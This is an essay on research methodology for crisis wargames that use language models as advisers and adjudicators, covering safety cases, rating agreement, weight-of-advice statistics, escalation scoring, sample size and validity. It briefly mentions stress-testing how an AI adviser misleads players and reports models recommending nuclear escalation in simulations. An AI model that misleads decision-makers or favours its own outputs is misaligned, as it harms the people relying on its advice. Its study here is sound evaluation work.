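Matlin argues that no wargame using language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Matlin thinks ordinary benchmarks can't establish safety here, and that a wargame can expose failures but is not itself a safety case. For now, he would use open-ended wargames to stress-test AI agents that influence decisions. That would include a game designed to find out how an AI adviser misleads people, but not one that a government uses to decide whether to send a real frigate.

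*Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), which concerns groups of AI agents rather than wargames, divides a safety case into hazard, claims, evidence, defeaters and monitoring obligations. In the strait game, the hazard might be that biased rulings make dangerous advice look safe. The organisers would claim that their conclusion doesn't depend on the adjudicator, and offer a second adjudicator's rulings as evidence. A defeater is anything that would undermine the claim, such as discovering that both adjudicators used the same model. The monitoring obligation would be to repeat the checks whenever the model or its instructions changed.

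Many games without language models would fail the same audit. Epstein reports that the research organisation CNA uses the term "hand wave" for events that break a game's rules because the umpires have lost track of their assumptions. League and Dawson say that most of the self-described analytic wargames they reviewed did not adequately account for errors and biases or run enough baseline games for comparison. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* argues that the usual way of building scenarios often biases games towards the worst case before the umpires make any rulings. If only games with language models need a safety case, a ministry can avoid the requirement by having human umpires make the rulings, even if they keep no records.

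There are still reasons to hold a model to a higher standard than a human umpire. A single model can adjudicate every game in a study, so its biases won't average out as those of several umpires might. Compton and colleagues also observed that players are less likely to challenge a model's rulings. On the other hand, organisers can have a model rule on the same move 50 times to see how much its rulings vary, whereas an expert will remember her first answer. Worman and Rooney, writing in Defense One, consider AI fairly safe in wargames when people can cross-check the results, and most dangerous in a new kind of game about a poorly understood problem. A nuclear crisis game with an AI adjudicator is close to the second case.

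Matlin's demand therefore seems right for games that inform policy, but too narrow if it exempts human adjudicators. The organisers of any such game should record the reasons for rulings and obtain second rulings. If a model adjudicates, they should also show how often it contradicts itself and whether it favours the adviser.

### Checking the rulings

Organisers can start by choosing an adviser and an adjudicator from different developers. The two models may still share assumptions, because they probably learned from much of the same text. To check, organisers can run games with each model as adviser and have both models rule on every game. If each adviser's teams do best when that adviser's model also adjudicates, shared assumptions are probably inflating the results.

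People should review at least the rulings that result in deaths or escalate the crisis. A reviewer who sees the model's ruling first may simply accept it. The reviewer can instead make a blind second ruling, seeing the orders and the facts of the scenario but not the model's ruling or whether the team had an AI adviser.

Suppose two adjudicators independently rule on 40 tense encounters at sea and decide whether each one leads to an exchange of fire:

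| | B rules that it does | B rules that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A rules that it does | 6 | 6 |
| A rules that it doesn't | 2 | 26 |

A and B agree on 32 of the 40 encounters, or 80 percent. Because A predicts fire in 30 percent of encounters and B in 20 percent, they would be expected to agree by chance in 62 percent (0.30 × 0.20 for fire plus 0.70 × 0.80 for no fire). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (0.80 − 0.62) ÷ (1 − 0.62), or about 0.47. A score of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

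The adjudicators are much less reliable than their 80 percent agreement suggests, because they agreed on only 6 of the 14 encounters in which at least one of them predicted fire. The organisers should look closely at the eight disagreements, especially if a conclusion about the adviser depends on them. High agreement wouldn't prove that the rulings were right, since two copies of one model could agree almost every time and share the same mistake.

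Recording the reasons for each ruling helps explain why adjudicators disagree. If one assumed that the warning shot came at night and another assumed daylight, the organisers can add the time of day to the scenario and ask both to rule again. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its ruling. The organisers can test this by changing the fact the model cites and seeing whether the ruling changes.

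The most informative check is to replay a move under another ruling. The organisers keep all events before the warning shot the same and prepare two bulletins, one in which the shell lands harmlessly and one in which it kills a sailor. New teams then play Merrow, and each receives one of the bulletins at random. Epstein's replays kept all later actions the same, so they couldn't show how players would have reacted. With new teams, the organisers can see whether Merrow attacks after both rulings or only when the sailor dies.

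## Measuring reliance on advice and escalation

Organisers can use second rulings and replays to work out how much of a result came from the adjudicator. To measure the effect of the advice, they also need to know what the players intended before they read it. In the strait game, the only evidence that the president had already chosen the frigate was her account at the debrief.

### What to record

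| Record | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Judgement before advice | Each player's preferred order and the options they considered, written privately |
| Advice | The full text, when it arrived and who opened it |
| Final decision | The order as the team wrote it, before adjudication |
| Confidence | Each player's rating with the first judgement and again with the final decision |
| Chat logs | Every question to the adviser and every answer, with times |
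| Team discussion | A recording, so that analysts can tell who brought up the advice and who objected |
| Debrief | The players' own account of what changed their minds |

The first row is the most important one for organisers to include. As *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out, a final answer close to the advice can come from someone who moved a long way towards it or from someone who started close and hardly moved.

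At the debrief, facilitators should ask how the team reached its decision before they mention the AI adviser. They can then show players their first judgements and ask what changed. People may misremember their reasons or prefer not to admit that a machine persuaded them, so the debrief can help explain changes in the written record but can't replace that record.

### Weight of advice

Psychologists usually measure reliance with the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance to the advice that a person covers:

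weight of advice = (final judgement − initial judgement) ÷ (advice − initial judgement)

Suppose a player first chooses an action on rung 3 of the escalation ladder, the adviser recommends rung 7, and the player then settles on rung 5. The weight of advice is (5 − 3) ÷ (7 − 3), or 0.5. A player who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it scores 1.

Studies typically report an average weight of advice of about 0.3, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved their estimates 32 percent of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37 percent when it was neutral and 48 percent when it suggested high quality. No other feature of the people or tasks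 independently predicted the overall weight.

Two groups can respond very differently to advice and still have the same average shift towards it. The average is 0.3 if ten presidents each move 30 percent of the way towards a recommended attack, and also if seven ignore the recommendation and three order the attack. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) avoids this problem by reporting the share of people who changed their answer separately from how far they moved. Organisers of crisis games should do the same, and plot every team's result.

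### Where the formula fails

If the advice matches the player's first judgement, the formula divides by zero. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, an experiment on how patients with schizophrenia take advice, excluded the 2.33 percent of answers where this happened. It will happen much more often on a ladder with seven rungs. First judgements and advice would match one time in seven even if both fell on rungs at random, and they will match more often than that because sensible people and models will tend to choose the same few rungs. Excluding these cases also discards players whom the advice made more confident, and that confidence can matter a great deal if a colleague disagrees with them.

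A player can also move away from the advice or go beyond it. Suppose she starts on rung 3, the adviser recommends rung 5 and she drops to rung 1. The formula above gives −1. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* uses a version that ignores the direction of movement, which would give her a 1, as if she had followed the advice completely. The same study reports that people overshoot the advice in about 6 percent of cases in the literature, and follows the common practice of reducing those scores to 1. That does little harm when people are estimating the distance between two cities. But in a crisis game, a team that starts on rung 3, receives advice to seize a vessel on rung 4 and goes to open war on rung 6 has a weight of 3. Reducing that to 1 would hide the team's escalation beyond the advice, which is the most important event in the game.

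The formula also treats all rungs as equally far apart. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) instead assigns −2 points to de-escalation, 0 to keeping the status quo, 4 to posturing, 12 to non-violent escalation, 28 to violent escalation and 60 to nuclear escalation. Suppose a team starts on rung 5 (firing on a single target), receives advice to use nuclear weapons and settles on rung 6 (open conventional fighting). Its weight of advice is 0.5 by rung number but 0 under the points system, which classes rungs 5 and 6 as violent escalation. Neither figure is the correct one, so organisers should check whether their conclusion holds under both.

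Advice can also change which options a team considers without changing its rung. If the president planned to send the frigate and, after reading the advice, sends it with a private message, her highest rung is still 3 and the formula gives 0, even though the message may be what ends the crisis. Organisers can detect this by having players list their options before and after the advice, then using the logs and recordings to trace where each new option came from.

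Some of a team's movement comes from its own discussion. Suppose unadvised teams that start on rung 3 end on rung 4. If advised teams start on rung 3, receive advice to go to rung 7 and end on rung 5, their weight of advice is 0.5. But the advice appears to account for only one of the two rungs, so 0.25 is a fairer figure. The organisers also have to decide before play whether a team's initial judgement is the leader's judgement or the median of all members' judgements.

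Even with good data, the measured weight on advice can depend on the method of averaging. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, 69 people forecast things such as the number of applications to a city grant programme. They received preset numbers that the researchers presented as advice from different sources. When the researchers pooled all the rounds and fitted one weight to each source, the weight was 0.65 for a city's official AI system and 0.55 for a human expert. When they instead averaged each person's weights, dropped rounds with very small gaps and kept every weight between 0 and 1, it was 0.38 for the AI system and 0.44 for the human expert. Which source appears to have had more influence therefore depends on the method, although the uncertainty around the pooled figures is wide enough that there may be no real difference between the sources.

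The pooled method gives more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the first forecast. If one person moves 80 units towards advice 100 units away, and another moves 1 unit towards advice 10 units away, their average weight is 0.45, but the pooled weight is 0.79. Organisers should choose the method before they see the data.

Free-form orders don't come with numbers. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) measured how similar the final text was to the AI's text, on a scale from 0 to 1. People more confident in their own planning stayed further from the AI's text, and people more confident in the AI stayed closer to it. Similarity is easy to calculate but risky for military orders, since "send the frigate" and "do not send the frigate" are nearly identical texts. It is safer to have people classify the action each order calls for, without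 knowing which arm of the experiment it came from.

### Separating reliance from good reliance

Suppose one group of teams adopts all the sound advice and ignores all the flawed advice, while another moves halfway towards every recommendation. If half the advice is sound, both groups give the advice an average weight of 0.5, but only the first uses the adviser well. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes appropriate reliance as using advice when it helps and resisting it when it doesn't.

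To measure both, organisers need to cross the quality of the advice with the quality of the first judgement:

| | Sound advice | Flawed advice |
|---|---|---|
| Sound first judgement | Nothing to change | Good reliance means keeping the first judgement |
| Flawed first judgement | Good reliance means adopting the advice | Neither source helps |

Of the four cells, only the two in which either the person or the model is right, but not both, show whether people can tell good advice from bad. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used this approach with 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with links to medical sources and could revise. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. When the doctors were wrong and the model was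 right, they adopted its answer 64.3 percent of the time. When they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6 percent of the time.

The doctors also judged whether the sources supported the model's answer. When they thought at least one source supported it, they adopted correct advice in 76.9 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent when they thought none did. But they resisted incorrect advice in only 8 of 23 cases when a source seemed to support it, compared with 23 of 25 when none seemed to.

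These last figures come from few cases, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the supporting sources at random. A doctor who already found the answer convincing may have read its sources more generously, so the sources may not have caused the change of mind. A wargame could test this by having the adviser give every team the same wrong range for Kest's missiles. For half the teams, chosen at random, the adviser would also cite a real page of the intelligence summary that doesn't contain the figure. If those teams checked the map less often than the others, the reference would be the likely cause.

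Crisis decisions rarely have a correct answer, so organisers can't fill in the whole table for choices such as whether to send the frigate. They can fill it in for facts on which the decision depends. If a team planned to keep the frigate 70 kilometres from Kest's missiles but moved it to 30 after reading the false claim that the missiles reach only 20, it replaced a sound judgement with a flawed one, whether or not sending the frigate was right.

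### What the experiments on automation bias found

In Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment, the 9,000 participants each judged ten aircraft after five practice rounds, and changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. The study is best known for finding that the estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice rose and then fell with knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20 percent for people with the least, peaked at 25 percent for people with a little more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that greater knowledge corrects this.

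Skill at the task also mattered. People who got every practice round wrong later changed their answers over 25 percent of the time when the advice came from an AI, compared with 18 percent for people who got every practice round right.

The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than its name suggests, because it includes every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. A supplementary analysis comes closer to measuring good reliance. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that were corrections rose from about 50 percent for those with the least AI background to nearly 70 percent for those with the most. The top of the curve is also based on few people, since three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs to 1. The survey dates from 2022, and many people have since used language models. It still gives organisers a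 reason to ask players about their experience with AI before the game and spread the experienced ones evenly across the arms.

Changes of answer are also a poor measure of distrust. Kahn and colleagues reported that West Point cadets failed to follow correct AI advice about 45 percent of the time, or in 229 of 516 trials, but they counted advice as followed only when a cadet changed an answer. The 516 trials appear to be all the easier rounds in which cadets had AI advice, and that advice should have been correct in only about half of them, or roughly 258. Using 258 as the total would raise the rejection rate to 89 percent. But the cadets had identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, so in most of the 229 trials they had probably given the right answer already and had nothing to change. The reported rate is therefore poor evidence that cadets distrust AI.

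Kahn and colleagues' other results are more useful. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, and they hardly distinguished between human and AI advisers. The comparison group, made up of members of the public, responded much the same whether or not the adviser had been tested.

The measured rate of reliance on wrong advice can depend heavily on the denominator. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study gave up a correct answer for the model's wrong one in 17 decisions. That is 2.3 percent of all 736 decisions, but 35 percent of the 48 in which the doctor was right and the model was wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists gave up a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent. As a share of all decisions, the pathologists did worse than the doctors, but the two AI systems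 may have made mistakes at different rates. A government needs the share of all decisions to estimate how often an adviser will cause harm, and the share of cases in which the advice could have misled people to judge how well they resist bad advice.

The advice given to the pathologists, which did not come from a language model, led them to change more correct judgements to incorrect ones (38) than incorrect judgements to correct ones (29). The rate of these harmful changes stayed at about 7 percent under time pressure, but the resulting errors seemed to get larger. Organisers of a crisis game should therefore record how serious each mistake was as well as whether it happened.

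Experiments with language models have had mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. In their later trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. *AI Consilium* also describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not fully prevent this. The gain in Chanda and colleagues' study was large by comparison, but the study had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the gain could have come from a second look at the question.

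None of these experiments studied a team deciding whether to use force. They are most useful for showing how to measure reliance, because reliance rates depend heavily on the task and on how often the adviser is wrong.

### Four ways to score escalation

Researchers can score a game by its highest rung, its average rung, the move in which a side first uses force, or expert ratings. In this invented record of one game in the strait, the scores disagree about which side escalated more:

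| Move | Merrow's order | Rung | Kest's order | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sends a frigate into view | 3 | Offers talks about the crew | 1 |
| 2 | Blocks Kest's main port | 4 | Puts missile batteries on alert | 3 |
| 3 | Keeps the port blocked | 4 | Fires on one Merrowan patrol boat, killing nobody | 5 |
| 4 | Keeps the port blocked | 4 | Offers to release the crew | 1 |
| 5 | Keeps the port blocked | 4 | Releases ten of the crew | 1 |
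| 6 | Keeps the port blocked | 4 | Offers talks about cable work | 1 |

| Score | Merrow | Kest | Who escalated more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest rung | 4 | 5 | Kest |
| Average rung | 3.8 | 2.0 | Merrow |
| First use of force (rung 5 or above) | Never | Move 3 | Kest |
| Median rating by three experts, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 5 | Merrow |

Kest's escalation peaked higher because it fired the only shot, but Merrow's was higher on average because it kept up its blockade while Kest made concessions. If the organisers count a blockade as force, Merrow used force first, in move 2. Two of the experts blame Merrow for leaving Kest few alternatives, while the third thinks that shooting at a crewed boat was worse than anything Merrow did.

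Rivera and colleagues' results contain a disagreement of this kind. Their score is a weighted count of each country's actions, averaged over countries and days. In the neutral scenario, GPT-4 averaged 9.78 but took no violent actions. Llama-2-Chat averaged 4.44, although it took about six violent actions per run and used nuclear weapons four times in ten runs. On this scale, 15 acts of posturing count as much as one nuclear attack, and 30 acts of de-escalation cancel one. A model that builds up its forces every day can therefore score worse than one that occasionally uses nuclear weapons.

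The timing of measurements can also hide escalation. An appendix to *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* gives GPT-4's escalation score in the neutral scenario as 4.85 on day 1, 10.80 on day 8 and 5.75 on day 14. Comparing only days 1 and 14 would miss most of the rise.

For a study of whether advice makes war more likely, the best main score is probably whether the team ordered force at any point. Organisers should define force before play. This score is easy to understand, and a long run of minor actions can't outweigh an attack. But it treats a shot at a patrol boat and a nuclear strike alike, so organisers should also report the highest rung of the escalation ladder that the team's orders reached. They should score orders rather than outcomes, because outcomes also depend on the adjudicator.

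Expert ratings take the best account of context, such as whether a blockade left the other side a way out. Like adjudicators, the experts shouldn't know which teams had an adviser, and the organisers should publish how far the experts disagreed. If a game ends after move 6 and nobody has used force, the organisers should record "none by move 6", since a team might have attacked in move 7.

### Counting teams instead of players

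Merrow's three players jointly write one order. If the organisers entered it once for each player, they would appear to have three times as much evidence as they do. When the outcome is the team's order, the sample size is the number of teams.

Suppose each of two arms has 24 teams, and the outcome is whether a team uses force. With a 5 percent two-sided test, the organisers have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about as large as 30 percent against 70 percent, or roughly 7 teams against 17. This calculation uses a standard approximation, and a stricter exact test would have a somewhat lower chance of detecting the difference. If the true rates were 40 and 60 percent, the chance would be only about 29 percent. Raising it to 80 percent would take about 97 teams in each arm, or 582 people in total with three to a team.

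Small studies also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 24 teams per arm and rates around 50 percent, a difference must reach about 29 percentage points to be statistically significant. If the true difference is 20 points, any significant result will overestimate that difference.

Some measures, such as each player's confidence after the discussion, come from individuals. But teammates have heard the same arguments, so their answers tend to be alike. To correct for this, statisticians divide the number of players by the design effect, which is 1 + (average team size − 1) × the correlation within teams. The study by Lamparth and colleagues had 214 players in 48 teams, or about 4.46 players per team. If the correlation within teams were 0.3, the design effect would be 1 + 3.46 × 0.3, or about 2.04, and the effective sample would be about 105 people. If teammates always gave identical answers,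 the effective sample would be 48, the number of teams.

The 0.3 is an assumption, so organisers should estimate the correlation from their own data. Private judgements that players write before discussion are probably much less correlated, which is another reason to collect them.

The analysis also needs to account for repeated moves by the same team. A team that attacks in move 3 is more likely to attack in move 4, so six moves by one team are not equivalent to one move by each of six teams. Horowitz and Kahn had about 90,000 aircraft judgements from 9,000 people, and their analysis accounted for each person having supplied ten.

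Organisers who can't recruit more teams can record each judgement as a score on a scale, which usually contains more information than a yes or no. They can also adjust for the score each team gave before it saw the advice. If first and final scores have a correlation of 0.5, this adjustment reduces the number of teams needed by about a quarter. Organisers can't use it for teams that see the advice first, because those teams have no independent first judgement.

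### Why a thousand runs don't remove a model's bias

A hypothetical example illustrates League and Dawson's point about running one model a thousand times. Suppose a model recommends force in 30 percent of its answers to the strait crisis. The margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way with 100 runs and about 3 with 1,000. But if experienced officials would recommend force 10 percent of the time, the model's rate is 20 points higher than theirs, and another thousand runs won't reduce that difference.

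More runs reduce random error, because answers that are too high offset answers that are too low. They don't reduce bias, which shifts all the answers in the same direction because it comes from things every run shares, such as the model's training and the wording of the prompt.

Using several models reduces the part of the bias that differs between them. Suppose the rates at which different models recommend force have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If an organiser estimates the average rate for all such models from 1,000 runs of just one, the estimate will typically be off by about 15 points, nearly all because of the choice of model. Splitting the 1,000 runs among five randomly chosen models would reduce the typical error to about 7 points.

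Averaging the advice of several models wouldn't remove a bias that they all share. In the second move of the game by Lamparth and colleagues, GPT-3.5 called up civilian reserves more often than the human teams did, GPT-4 more often gathered intelligence at home, and GPT-4o more often used special forces. Averaging the three would dilute those differences. But all three models also increased domestic defence production more often than the human teams did, and in the first move all three more often told the ships to hold fire unless fired upon, so their average would still differ from the human teams on both. The three models came from one developer. Models from several developers might share fewer biases, but only a comparison with people can show which ones remain.

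Games with human players have the same problem if every team receives the same planned mistake. Suppose 24 teams read that Kest's missiles reach 20 kilometres, and 18 miss the error. The organisers then have 24 observations of how teams respond to one wrong number, which may have been unusually easy or hard to spot. With the same number of players, they could split the teams into four groups of six and give each group a different mistake, such as a wrong range, a missing alert, an invented treaty or a misdated report. The estimate for each mistake would be rough, but the organisers could see whether teams miss errors in general or only the wrong range.

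## Judging whether a result applies to real crises

Researchers can measure reliance and escalation carefully and still end up with a poor guide to a real crisis. Suppose that teams with an AI adviser use force more often in the strait game than teams without one. A minister who reads this will ask whether the game was realistic, and a "yes" could mean at least four different things:

| Question | Researchers' term | How to find out |
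|---|---|---|
| Does the game look right to people who have done the job? | Face validity | Ask former officials to review the scenario |
| Do players reason as they would in a real crisis? | Part of ecological validity | Compare their discussions with records of real ones |
| Did the advice cause the difference between the groups? | Internal validity | Assign teams at random and vary only the advice |
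| Would the result hold with other players, scenarios and models? | External validity | Repeat the game and change each of these |

A game can look realistic in every detail and still be a poor guide to real crises. Imagine a version of the strait game played in an exact copy of Merrow's cabinet room. Retired admirals have checked every ship and missile, and actors read the news. Eight former officials play once, with an AI adviser, and order an air strike. Afterwards they say it felt like a real crisis. But naval charts cover the walls, so the players spend the day discussing ship positions, and nobody mentions the parliamentary vote that would have dominated a real cabinet meeting. No team plays without the adviser, so nobody can tell whether the advice led to the air strike. Because the game involves only one group, one crisis and one model, there is also little reason to expect the same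 result elsewhere.

A plain game on paper could give much better evidence about advice if many teams played it and the organisers randomly chose which teams got the adviser. Wargamers haven't always agreed. Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer (2021) write in *Wargaming as a Methodology* that the immersive nature of wargames and the guild-like communities around them have often resisted advances in social science.

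### How players behave and how leaders behave

Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider argue in *Wargaming for International Relations research* (2022) that wargames are a strong research method because of their ecological validity, meaning that people in a test act much as they would outside it. They usually compare wargames with survey experiments, in which people read a short description and answer questions alone. They think wargames are more immersive and let researchers use players who resemble real decision-makers. Players also have to deal with one another and with the consequences of their own choices.

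These are good reasons to prefer a wargame to a survey. But Tecott (2022) points out in *Article Review 157* that a wargame can be more realistic than a survey and still not realistic enough to support conclusions about real leaders. Players know that their decisions won't destroy any real cities. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues themselves want other researchers to test their claim.

An AI adviser makes ecological validity harder to establish. Researchers can check whether the players behave like ministers, but they can't check whether the players use the adviser as ministers would, because there is no public record of a cabinet consulting a language model in a crisis.

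Lin-Greenberg and colleagues also recommend using wargames to explain outcomes rather than to predict them. Tecott finds this too modest, because anyone who understands the causes of a behaviour should be better at predicting it, and researchers should learn something about the probable effect of one thing on another from a well-designed game that many groups play. She seems right about the direction of an effect, but perhaps not about its size. If advised teams used force 20 percentage points more often in several quite different games, a government would have good reason to worry about such advice, but no reason to expect an increase of exactly 20 points in real crises.

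### Comparing play with past crises

One way to check whether a game produces plausible behaviour is to compare it with crises in the International Crisis Behavior project, a long-running academic database. *What is Escalation?* (2024) uses the project's written accounts of 475 crises, which coders have turned into 15,487 entries recording who thought, said or did what.

Organisers of the strait game could look at past crises that began when one state seized another's ship, and count how often the other government responded with force. If governments did so in 10 percent of those crises and unadvised teams do so in 60 percent, something about the game probably encourages force. This comparison works only for the unadvised teams, because leaders in past crises had no language model to consult. A close match would show that the game has a believable baseline, but advice could still affect players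 differently from leaders in a real crisis.

A database of historical crises leaves out disputes that governments settled before they became crises, so it may make force look more common than it is. Language models have also helped to compile the historical record. *What is Escalation?* kept a detail if two experts reported it, or if one expert and a language model did. Including the model's work increased the number of entries from 9,358 to 15,487. This is a sensible way to get more data, but anyone who uses the entries to judge another language model should repeat the comparison with the human-only entries, since two models may misread a text in the same way.

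### The trap of recitation

Organisers could also test the adviser on past crises, but its answers may come from accounts of those crises in its training data. In-Q-Tel has connected Snow Globe to the same project, according to Brennan and colleagues, which gives organisers 496 historical crises as ready-made scenarios. They could give a model the facts President Kennedy had in October 1962 and see whether it recommends a naval blockade of Cuba, as he ordered. If it does, it may only be repeating his decision, because its training data includes many accounts of the Cuban missile crisis.

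League and Dawson call this recitation, and suspect that it explains why France always invaded Russia in 1812 in their Napoleonic games. They connect it with research from MIT and Boston University, in which language models did worse at tasks when the usual conditions no longer applied. Recitation makes test scores misleading, because an adviser that recites history will match the record almost perfectly but can't rely on recitation in a new crisis.

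League and Dawson propose finding out where a model stops reasoning by starting with the exact historical record and moving further from it in steps. Changing only the countries' names is a weak test, since the model may recognise the plot. A better test changes a fact that should alter the advice. In the Cuban case, organisers could replace the nuclear missiles with anti-aircraft missiles that can't reach the United States. A model that still recommends a blockade is probably reciting the history. League and Dawson expect models to recite less when given more detail about the game world. Organisers can test this by running the same steps with a short briefing and a long one.

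Invented countries reduce the problem but don't remove it. The two powers in *AI Arms and Influence* resembled the Cold War superpowers. The paper argues that history didn't determine the results, because three models behaved very differently in the same setting. This is good evidence that the models weren't all following the same historical pattern, but each could still have drawn on different parts of the history.

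Human players, like models, can rely on remembered history instead of reasoning about the scenario. A player who recognises a disguised Cuban missile crisis knows that the real one ended peacefully, which Kennedy could not know at the time. Organisers should ask at the debrief whether the scenario reminded players of a real event and, if so, when they noticed.

### Why nobody can calibrate the highest rungs

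Wargame results can't be checked against history near the top of the escalation ladder. The United States used two nuclear weapons against Japan in 1945, when no other country had any. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so there is no record of how leaders behave during one.

The absence of nuclear use in past crises is still informative, because if unadvised teams launch nuclear weapons in half of their games, the game is probably too violent. But researchers can't tell from the record how small the real risk is. Suppose they found 30 past crises similar to their scenario, none of which led to nuclear use. Even if the crises were independent and equally risky, a true rate of almost 10 percent per crisis would produce no nuclear use in about 1 in 20 such sets. Rates of 1 percent and 9 percent are therefore both compatible with the record, though a government would regard them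 very differently.

League and Dawson suggest some partial substitutes. One is to compare a model's choices with the mathematically best strategy. This works when the researchers know what each side wants and how much, but in a nuclear crisis they have to invent those values. Another is to check whether the model reasons consistently on the lower rungs, where real cases exist. However, a model that behaves sensibly up to rung 5 may not on rung 7.

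They also suggest comparing models with human players. Lakkaraju, Reinhardt and colleagues propose something similar for conflict models in general. Where real data are scarce, researchers could build and check these models using data from large numbers of experimental wargames. This can show whether a model plays as people do, but not whether people in a game act as they would with real missiles. If the human players are too ready to launch, a model that researchers have adjusted to match them will be too.

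### Experts and other players

Ministers rarely have time to take part in research, so organisers often recruit students or members of the public. *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) examines the best-known evidence on whether this matters. Kertzer had collected 26 studies that ran the same experiment on ordinary people and on political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. After correcting for the large number of tests, he found that the two groups responded differently to only 19 of 162 treatments, or 12 percent.

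But Guntermann and Lenz noticed that most of the treatments had no clear effect on either group, and two groups that both ignore a treatment will look alike. The groups differed on 43 percent of the 28 treatments that clearly affected the public, and on 63 percent of the 30 that clearly affected elites. These higher figures may exaggerate the gap, because choosing treatments that had a clear effect on one group favours cases in which chance inflated that effect. The evidence is too weak to assume either that students and officials respond to advice in the same way or that they don't.

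Guntermann and Lenz also found only 13 treatment effects for which researchers had reported checking that participants had taken in the treatment. In a game about AI advice, organisers should check that players read the advice and remember what it recommended. Otherwise, organisers may conclude that officials resist advice when the officials in the game never opened it.

Professionals may also differ from the public in their initial views on war. *Public and expert preferences in survey experiments in foreign policy* reports identical experiments with US State Department employees and ordinary Americans. The professionals were more opposed to military action against other democracies and had stronger preferences about war and peace in general. Pauly similarly found that elite players were more reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

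Students can still show how much advice changes officials' decisions, even if the two groups attack at different rates without it. Suppose students attack in 40 percent of unadvised games and 60 percent of advised ones, while officials attack in 10 and 30 percent. The students' attack rates are a poor guide to the officials', but advice adds 20 percentage points in both groups. Organisers can't know whether the effects match without some officials in both the advised and unadvised games. Even a few teams of officials are worth including, although they would reveal only a large difference from the students.

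### Another scenario and another model

Results can also change with the crisis. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six models with students at American universities, giving both the same briefings and menus of actions in simulations about the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and a wildfire in the United States. The models agreed with the students most in the wildfire simulation and least in the Arctic one, so testing only the wildfire would have overstated how humanlike the models were in the other crises.

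Across all the scenarios, the models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. Solopova and colleagues interpret this as models and people agreeing less as a crisis develops. They may be right, but the wildfire simulation, which had the most agreement, had only one round. Its absence from the second-round figures could explain some of the drop. A fairer comparison would use only the three scenarios that had both rounds.

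When organisers repeat a game, they should change one thing at a time. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) began with a crisis over Taiwan and then added four others, including one between Greece and Turkey over the waters around Cyprus. Drinkall, by contrast, built on the game by Rivera and colleagues but changed the countries, scenarios, actions and models. That was reasonable for a new study with its own questions, but if the two studies disagree about escalation, nobody can tell which change was responsible. An article in Lawfare, a national security publication, similarly complains that organisers of human wargame series often change so much between games that the results aren't comparable.

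The next step is to run a newer model through the original game. In the US-China game by Lamparth and colleagues, the teams simulated by all three models responded to China's posture, as the human teams did. GPT-3.5's teams also responded to how well the crew was trained, but the human teams and the two later models' teams did not. A researcher who had tested only GPT-3.5 would have reported a training effect that did not appear in the next model.

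In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, all eight models became more escalatory when the scenario emphasised possible American coercion over Greenland, but only three ever reached a peaceful American acquisition of the island. The first result has a fair chance of holding for a ninth model, while the second depends heavily on which model the researchers choose.

### Findings that expire

The CIA and In-Q-Tel published the account of their game eight months after playing it. That is quick for research, but new language models come out more often. By the time a ministry reads that a model gets missile ranges wrong in 5 percent of answers, it may be using a different model. The developer may also have withdrawn the old one, so nobody could repeat the study.

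Findings about a particular model, such as how often it recommends force or invents a fact, are the most likely to become outdated. League and Dawson consider it an open question whether research can produce lasting knowledge about language models in general, or only about one model at a time.

Findings about people should last longer. Players will still read at roughly the same speed in five years, so lengthy answers will still use up a short decision window. The best time to show advice, before or after a player's first judgement, also depends partly on human memory and attention, which don't change with each software release.

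Even so, the effect of advice order needs testing again. People who have used language models every day for years may treat advice from them differently than people in earlier experiments did. Advice may also be better argued now, and so more likely to change the mind of someone who has already written down an answer. If advice is nearly always right, seeing it first does less harm, but people may stop looking for the rare mistake.

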